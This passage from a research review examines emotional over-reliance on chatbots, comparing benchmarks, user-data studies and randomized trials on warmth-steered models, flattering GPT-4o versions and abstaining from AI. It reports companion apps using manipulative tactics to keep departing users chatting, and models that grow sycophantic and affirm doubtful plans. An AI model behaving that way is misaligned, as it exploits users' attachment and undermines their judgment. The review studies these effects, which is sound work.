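Counting, judging errors and the two most obvious differences in the rules don't fully explain the gap. The rest could come from other differences in the rules or from harder conversations in ImpactBench. Other rule differences can't be ruled out because OpenAI has not published its full policy. ImpactBench's experts rated the pressure on the chatbot as significant or extreme in 70.9% of the conversations they sampled. OpenAI's simulated users are also adversarial, but outsiders can't see how much pressure they apply.

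OpenAI could find out which explanation is right by running its own grader on ImpactBench's public transcripts. If the grader passed most of the conversations that Terra failed, that would mean the two groups mainly disagree about what a chatbot may say. If it failed most of them too, that would mean OpenAI's test is too easy.

However, Terra did better than Luna on both tests, though the difference on ImpactBench could be due to chance. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have published the most about reliance or users' well-being, make four of the five models that best avoided undesirable behaviour. Their training may have worked, but their models also scored well on ImpactBench overall, so the cause may be more general.

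### Disagreement about the rules

The reason for a rule against bringing users back is clearer with companion apps than with a chatbot that has only said "I'm here if you need me," where the rule may seem fussy. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes a study in which the apps used at least one manipulative tactic in more than 37% of conversations where the user was about to leave. Users then stayed longer, and sometimes sent up to 14 times as many messages or words after saying goodbye. A test that counts a polite invitation and a guilt trip as the same failure can't show which of the two a model has learned.

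Some of ImpactBench's outside experts questioned whether a feeling of intimacy with an AI is always harmful, and whether "real-world" connection should include talking to other people online. The experts judged the example conversations an adequate test of the behaviour in 20 of 33 assessments, were unsure in ten, and judged them inadequate in three.

Another outside study, *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), uses similar rules and also tests whether chatbots encourage harmful intimacy, dependence or prolonged engagement. Two of its researchers also worked on ImpactBench, so this agreement is weaker support than it looks.

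The same user behaviour can count in a chatbot's favour in one test and as a warning sign in another. Liu and colleagues tested 28 chatbots in 20-turn conversations with a simulated user who reveals more only if the chatbot responds well. In one example, a woman who is afraid of getting married opens up if the chatbot recognises that she fears losing control of her life, but withdraws if it cheerfully tells her that such nerves are normal. Her disclosure counts in the chatbot's favour, but the taxonomy by Nguyen and colleagues includes sharing one's private life among its 14 signs of possible over-reliance.

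Both can be reasonable, because a person has to trust someone to get help from them, and that trust can also grow into dependence. Liu and colleagues do not reward warmth alone. Chatbots built for role-play came near the bottom of their ranking, and the most common failing overall was sounding warm without giving real support.

### What real users wrote

Nguyen and colleagues, who published their taxonomy in November 2026, studied conversations donated by users of companion apps, excluding pure role-play. They found signs of over-reliance in 63.2% of these conversations but only 9.8% of users' messages.

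The 63.2% doesn't mean that most of these people were over-reliant. The most widespread sign was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, which included one user's request for a story about a chatbot's "life as a spy". Signs closer to exclusive attachment were much rarer. Five conversations contained a claim that only the chatbot could meet the user's needs, and five contained a statement that the user no longer needed to talk to others.

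The signs were also concentrated in a few conversations. Of the 72 conversations that contained any, five accounted for 61% of all such messages, while the typical conversation had four. The 2025 study of ChatGPT's voice users found a similar concentration among a few people.

Observable harm appeared in twelve conversations, or 10.5%. The researchers counted harm only when they could link it to the chatbot, so a user describing a bad day did not qualify. Most of the harm was negative emotion or dependency. One man told Replika that his wife had cheated on him, and it asked for his name. He was heartbroken and felt that it wasn't listening, though the conversation did not necessarily cause lasting harm.

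A good reply can also be followed by a bad outcome. When one woman's chatbot encouraged her to see a therapist, she answered that she couldn't afford one and was beginning to hate herself. Under INTIMA's rules, the chatbot's suggestion would probably count as setting a boundary, but Nguyen and colleagues recorded her answer among the harms.

One of the study's two senior researchers sits on OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. The donors chose to share their conversations, so they may not be typical of companion app users.

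### Patterns that take weeks to form

A harmful pattern can consist entirely of acceptable replies. Suppose a man tells a chatbot in September that he sings in a choir on Thursdays, and by late October he is chatting with it about films every Thursday evening. The conversations are pleasant and the chatbot says nothing wrong in any of them, but he has stopped going to choir. A grader can notice this only by comparing conversations held weeks apart.

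A test of how dependency develops over time would need dates, a record of earlier conversations and a simulated user whose life changes between them. ImpactBench's six-turn conversations have none of these, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark can't represent the slow growth of dependency. They plan to test much longer conversations, but even 200 turns in one sitting would not show whether someone comes back every night.

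Real transcripts only partly solve the problem. In the data Nguyen and colleagues used, only 63 people had donated histories with usable dates, and half of those histories covered a few hours or less. The researchers found only one instance of a user compulsively returning to the chatbot, so the data give little indication of how common this is.

They also tried to detect the 14 signs automatically by giving a language model each message with up to five messages before and after it. This worked acceptably for 12 signs. The model never caught the other two, compulsive return and no longer needing to talk to others, which are the signs closest to compulsive and exclusive reliance. This was a poor test because there were only six examples of the two combined, but giving the model a longer history would probably help more than reading each message better.

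A developer already has much of that history, but would have to analyse intimate conversations to use it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest collecting as little data as possible and matching the response to the strength of the evidence. If a user repeatedly lets the chatbot decide how they should feel, the chatbot could ask for their own view before giving advice. They would require much stronger evidence before a company restricted someone's access, because a false alarm could disrupt a relationship that the person finds helpful.

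## Whether users become less dependent: evidence from experiments

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,028 British adults that tested whether a chatbot's manner affects its users. The researchers adjusted the model while it was running, rather than retraining it, to vary how much it behaved like a friend.

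### A dial for relationship-seeking

A language model passes text through a series of layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Kirk and colleagues took Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, and about 16,000 pairs of example replies. One reply in each pair was relationship-seeking and the other was impersonal. They then trained a single list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding it to the activations at layer 31 makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it makes impersonal ones more likely:

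steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ controls how relationship-seeking the model is. At 0 the model behaves normally, at +1 it is very warm and personal, and at −1 it is cold and formal. In a preliminary study, 297 people found the model steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with little loss of coherence.

Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can persuade a model to drop them. In tests with simulated users who asked for a different style, such as "talk to me like we're close friends", models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

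Raising λ also makes the model more sycophantic. Its average score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. Some of the effects on users may therefore come from the chatbot agreeing with them more, rather than from it acting like a friend.

In the main trial, participants were randomly assigned to one of five settings, from −1 to +1. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either their own well-being or British policy, with a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. They talked for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 people finished. In a separate study, 1,506 people from the same pool had only one session and answered more questions a month later. Participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies, so comparisons between the studies are less reliable than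 those within each.

The table compares the relationship-seeking settings (λ above 0) with the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0) over the four-week trial. All scales run from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference with relationship-seeking models |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first conversation | +11 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference |
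| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |

A chatbot's manner can therefore change how attached people feel to it. The OpenAI and MIT trial found no clear difference in users' behaviour between an engaging and a distant voice, but it relied on written instructions, which are a weaker way to change a model.

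### Liking the chatbot less and missing it more

Research on addiction distinguishes "liking", the pleasure of an experience, from "wanting", the drive to have it again. They usually go together, but a smoker can crave the day's twentieth cigarette and hardly enjoy it.

Kirk and colleagues found signs of a similar split. People gradually found the relationship-seeking models less engaging and the colder ones more engaging, so the relationship-seeking models lost most of their lead. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by about two points a week across all the models, and faster with the relationship-seeking ones. In the single-session study, a relationship-seeking model had no clear effect on people's interest in AI companionship a month later, so repeated use seems to matter.

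The researchers also tracked how each person changed over time. About 23% came to like the chatbot less while becoming sadder to stop, which the researchers call a signal of "dependency formation". Giving people a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one led to about one more case for every 23 people, which implies a rise from roughly 21% to 25%. The difference was larger, at one more case for every 11 people, when those with a relationship-seeking model who talked about personal matters were compared with those with a relationship-avoiding model who talked about policy.

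"Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern. Only the direction of each trend counted, so a person could fit the pattern with very slight changes. The study measured wanting with one question, asked four times, and the answers rose mainly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose the chatbot. A man who enjoyed his daily chats, found them a bit repetitive by the end and was still sorry to see them stop would fit the pattern, even if he had never missed an evening with friends.

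At the end, participants learned that the servers would shut down and could either leave or spend extra time saying goodbye, which 44% did. People with relationship-seeking models were not clearly more likely to say goodbye, partly because many people with the coldest model did too. At the coldest setting, 15.8% felt more negative about the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings. This fits users' complaints that a cold reply at an emotional moment can hurt.

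### Moderate warmth and immediate ratings

People felt most attached to the chatbot when its warmth was moderate, around λ = 0.5. Their sadness at stopping, sense of it as a friend and interest in future companionship all peaked there. At λ = 1, they seemed to find it excessive.

Making an extremely affectionate companion somewhat less affectionate could therefore make people more attached to it. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 corresponded to λ = 0.28. At that level, a slightly warmer update would probably increase attachment, and a developer would probably have to make the model cooler to reduce it. The estimate is rough because an automated grader placed each model on the scale using one reply to each of 100 prompts.

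The trial also gives direct evidence that immediate ratings overstate how much people will like a friendly chatbot later. People found the friendly chatbot more engaging at first, but this lead shrank by 62% over the month. In the earlier example with two replies, the checklist needed a weight above 0.2 to outweigh the affectionate reply's two-point lead in the ratings. If that lead also shrank by 62%, to 0.76 points, a weight above 0.076 would be enough.

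Later ratings would still favour the affectionate reply, though by less. They also would not fully measure the problem, because people can find a chatbot less engaging and still be sadder to lose it. A developer that wants to reduce attachment has to measure it separately from ratings.

It is less certain that this would improve anyone's health. After four weeks, relationship-seeking models had made no discernible difference to a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being, or to one of loneliness and social connection. The 95% confidence interval for the first measure ran from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, so a large average effect is unlikely. A few people could still have been severely affected, because if 1% of users got worse by a full standard deviation, the average would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations. The trial also accepted people who were well, so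 most participants probably had little over-reliance to begin with.

### Talking about personal matters

The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the chatbot's manner did. People who talked about their own lives scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed policy, about three times the effect of a relationship-seeking model. Part of this gap may come from how reliance was measured. People reported whether they acted on the chatbot's advice or wished they could discuss problems with it between sessions, and both questions fit personal problems better than policy debates.

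A second group of experiments also suggests that a good conversation can make people come back even when the chatbot doesn't declare affection. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. The AI was ChatGPT in one experiment and Claude in another. Both the AI and the human listeners were instructed to be supportive and empathetic.

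People rated the AI's support as better than a person's only if they had chosen the AI. But talking to it made them more willing to choose an AI next time, even if they had wanted a person. Shi and colleagues also report results from a 28-day study of 981 people with OpenAI, whose description matches the OpenAI and MIT trial. Daily conversations shifted participants' preferences towards AI and away from people, but only when the conversations became personal.

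Removing pet names and claims of love won't stop every user from turning to a chatbot more often. A model could follow every rule about exclusive attachment and still have this effect simply by being easy to talk to. That need not be harmful. The nurse who writes to a chatbot after bad shifts presumably came back because it helped the first time.

### Flattery and other people

Training might also affect how people feel about their friends and family. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this in a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. One group discussed personal dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that affirmed their views, a second with a neutral version and a third with a version that challenged their views. A fourth group had no AI conversations. The dilemmas often involved doubtful plans,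 such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

On a seven-point scale, the gap between people's willingness to ask the AI for advice and their willingness to ask someone close to them was 0.37 points smaller with the flattering version than with the neutral one. The flattering version also left people slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, versus 5.70), but they did not spend less time with others.

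The likely reason is that users compare the people in their lives with the AI, and those used to a chatbot that always agrees may notice more when a relative interrupts them. People with the neutral AI felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points. With the flattering AI, the difference was only 0.13 points. Lower satisfaction was associated more with this smaller difference than with the AI's warmth by itself.

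These results support training against flattery, which OpenAI and Anthropic already do. They provide less evidence about training a model to recommend other people, because the versions did not differ in that way. Users might also undo the benefit by choosing the flattering version if they could. In a separate experiment, 54.6% of 500 people who tried all three versions wanted to continue with the flattering one.

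### Two weeks without AI assistants

Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to stop for $40 a week. They randomly assigned each person to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked for messages sent to ChatGPT from any device.

Those who stopped using AI for two weeks became about 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group. They also met people in person more often and felt more supported. Their emotional state and general well-being did not clearly improve. In a survey two weeks after the trial, when people could use AI again, the two-week group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations.

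Productivity was the most common use of ChatGPT for 84.4% of these people, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection, so most participants were not using it for company. Some participants wrote that they had asked relatives for recipes or thought through ideas with colleagues instead of asking an AI. People who had been using ChatGPT for longer benefited more, but those who used it for more minutes a day did not benefit more.

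Training aimed only at emotional conversations can't address this kind of displacement. Suppose a man used to ring his mother every Sunday to ask how to cook something, and now asks ChatGPT. Its answer about roasting a chicken is correct, friendly and brief, and breaks no rule about exclusive attachment, but he no longer talks to his mother about it. A chatbot that told him to ring her whenever he asked about food would soon annoy him, so the remedy may be to change the product instead, for example by adding features that help people work or plan together. Zhao and colleagues suggest designing for this kind of collaboration.

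The trial removed every use of AI at once, so it can't show how much each use contributed. Emotional conversations may still matter, even if they are rare, because a few about a breakup could affect someone's social life more than hundreds about spreadsheets.

There are also reasons to be careful with the main result. Participants knew whether they had given up AI for one day or two weeks, and those who expected a benefit may have been more likely to report one. The researchers designed the trial to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations, three times the effect they found on loneliness. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, who could earn a much larger bonus. The researchers adjusted for missing answers, but no adjustment can fully correct for unknown differences between those who stayed and those who left.

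After two weeks without AI, people did not clearly become less dependent on it. At the later survey, the two-week group said they used AI less, but usage records from those who shared them showed no significant difference between the groups. The groups also did not differ significantly in problematic use.

The results fit those of *Living with AI Companions* (2026), an observational study in which sustained use of AI for companionship predicted lower well-being, partly through less contact with people. By contrast, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a smaller, 21-day experiment in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. But with fewer than 100 people in each group, the trial could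 easily have missed an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found.

In the trials by Kirk and Ibrahim and their colleagues, changing a chatbot's manner changed how people felt about it or about others. But only taking the chatbot away clearly changed how often people saw each other. Developers who change a few sentences in a reply will probably have only a small effect on people's behaviour.

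### Whether "attachment" and "addiction" are the right words

It is also unclear what the measures in these studies have in common. A review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues examined 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots, and found that the studies did not show either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction (as described in Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached*).

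In classic attachment theory, a person who is attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them when upset, feels distressed when separated from them and uses them as a secure base from which to explore the world. The trial by Kirk and colleagues measured sadness at separation and, to some extent, the wish to turn to the chatbot with problems. It did not test whether the chatbot served as a secure base.

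That last part matters for training because it means a strong bond with a chatbot need not compete with other relationships. A child who has a secure base is more willing to play with others, and a chatbot that gave someone the confidence to call an old friend would do something similar. The student in the earlier example turns to her chatbot in distress and panics when it is unavailable, but it doesn't help her go out into the world. Her problem is that she relies on it exclusively, and asking users about sadness would not distinguish her reliance from the widower's fondness.

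Addiction requires more than a strong habit. By the criteria in Dolan's article, people with problematic use lose control of the habit, let it displace other priorities, or continue despite conflict and harm. Emotional over-reliance, as defined here, covers much of the same behaviour but requires no diagnosis. A developer can reasonably try to help the student without deciding whether she is addicted.

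The choice of words affects measurement. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that many scales of "AI dependence" come from work on social media, smartphone or internet addiction, and that scales built around symptoms such as craving may mix emotional with practical dependence. According to *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, some research treats a feeling of "incompleteness" without AI as a sign of an emotional bond. A translator who uses a chatbot for terminology might feel incomplete during an outage the day before a deadline. Training the chatbot to be less affectionate would not change her answer, and if a trial included enough people like her, real improvement among others would be hard to see.

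The review did not try to cover every study, and the original records of its literature search no longer exist, so the researchers had to check the included studies again. Weak evidence for addiction also does not show that nobody is addicted. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) presents the opposite view, from researchers who found addictive patterns in 334 Reddit posts and think chatbot design is partly to blame. Such posts can show that some people feel they have lost control, but not how many. For people attached to a chatbot, real-world relationships helped most, which supports the aim of encouraging such relationships.

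### Whether people follow the suggestion

A chatbot's suggestion to contact a friend or relative helps only if the user acts on it. No published study appears to have tracked whether people who rely emotionally on a chatbot follow such suggestions.

The closest evidence is about advice in general. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed health, careers or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed hobbies.

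The high figure for hobbies suggests that people say yes to this question rather easily, so the 16-percentage-point difference is more informative than the 75.6%. The advice also didn't improve long-term well-being compared with a chat about hobbies. And taking a suggested walk is easier than telephoning a flatmate after two months of silence.

*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) is closer in subject, though it concerns suicidal thoughts. It measures how many times, up to ten, a user can refuse outside help before the chatbot stops recommending it, and whether the chatbot asks what makes seeking help difficult. These measures are useful for assessing the chatbot's replies, but they can't show whether users go on to seek help.

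### The missing trial

There also appears to be no study that compares how dependent users are before and after a developer trains a model to reduce emotional over-reliance. The reductions OpenAI reported concern the model's replies, not users' dependence. Forum studies compare periods before and after an update, but they measure what people discuss. *Large Language Lovers* (2026), for example, found that posts about model changes in companion communities jumped when GPT-5 came out, and that talk about relationship experiences then declined. People may have become less attached, or complaints about the update may have displaced other topics.

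A developer could fill this gap by running a six-month A/B test with consenting adults and having outside researchers analyse the results.

The two models should differ only in the training meant to reduce over-reliance. Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5 would not work, because so much else changed. The developer would randomly assign participants to a version without telling them which one they had. Their messages would have to stay with the assigned model unless someone was in danger, because automatic switching could give both groups the same replies at the moments that matter most. The developer could give the comparison group the new version at the end, so they would not be denied it permanently.

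| Question | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Do users depend less on the chatbot? | Separate questions on emotional and practical dependence, every month |
| How do they cope without it? | A planned day without the chatbot at the start and end, with short surveys |
| Do they follow suggestions to contact people? | A question a few days later about whom they have contacted, put to both groups |
| Do they see more of others? | Brief daily reports in some weeks |
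| Do they simply move to another chatbot? | Questions about all AI services, including for people who leave the trial |
| Are they better off? | Established scales of loneliness, depression and well-being, during the trial and six months later |

Researchers need to ask both groups whether they called a friend, because many people would have done so whichever model they used. If 40% of people using the new model called a friend, compared with 35% of those using the old one, the training may have led about 5 in 100 people to call.

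In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), Hwang, Li and colleagues asked 110 people who already had an AI companion to talk to a plain study chatbot once a week. From the third week, their view of the study chatbot began to move closer to their view of their own companion. If people carry their expectations over to a new chatbot, the effect of giving it a cooler manner could fade over time.

The trial would also need the right participants. For two groups of equal size, a common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect:

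people in each group ≈ 16 ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

Detecting an effect of 0.1, about what Zhao and colleagues found for loneliness after removing AI altogether, would require 1,600 people in each group. Retraining might well have a smaller effect on average, and detecting an effect of 0.05 would require 6,400 people in each group. Repeated measurements can lower these numbers, but dropouts raise them.

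Among people who are already over-reliant, the effect could be much larger. If it were 0.5, 64 people in each group would be enough, but they would be harder to find. If 0.15% of weekly users qualified, as in OpenAI's estimate of heightened attachment, the developer would have to screen about 85,000 users to find 128. If only one in five recruits were really over-reliant and the others did not change, the average effect would fall to 0.1, and each group would again need 1,600 people.

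A company with hundreds of millions of users could recruit that many, but the ethical decisions are harder. Participants may be lonely or unwell, and they would need to know before agreeing that researchers would study their intimate conversations with the chatbot. They would also need to be able to leave at any time and have access to a clinician. The researchers should decide in advance when to stop the experiment. A better score for the retrained model's replies would not justify continuing if people using it became lonelier, even if they depended on it less.
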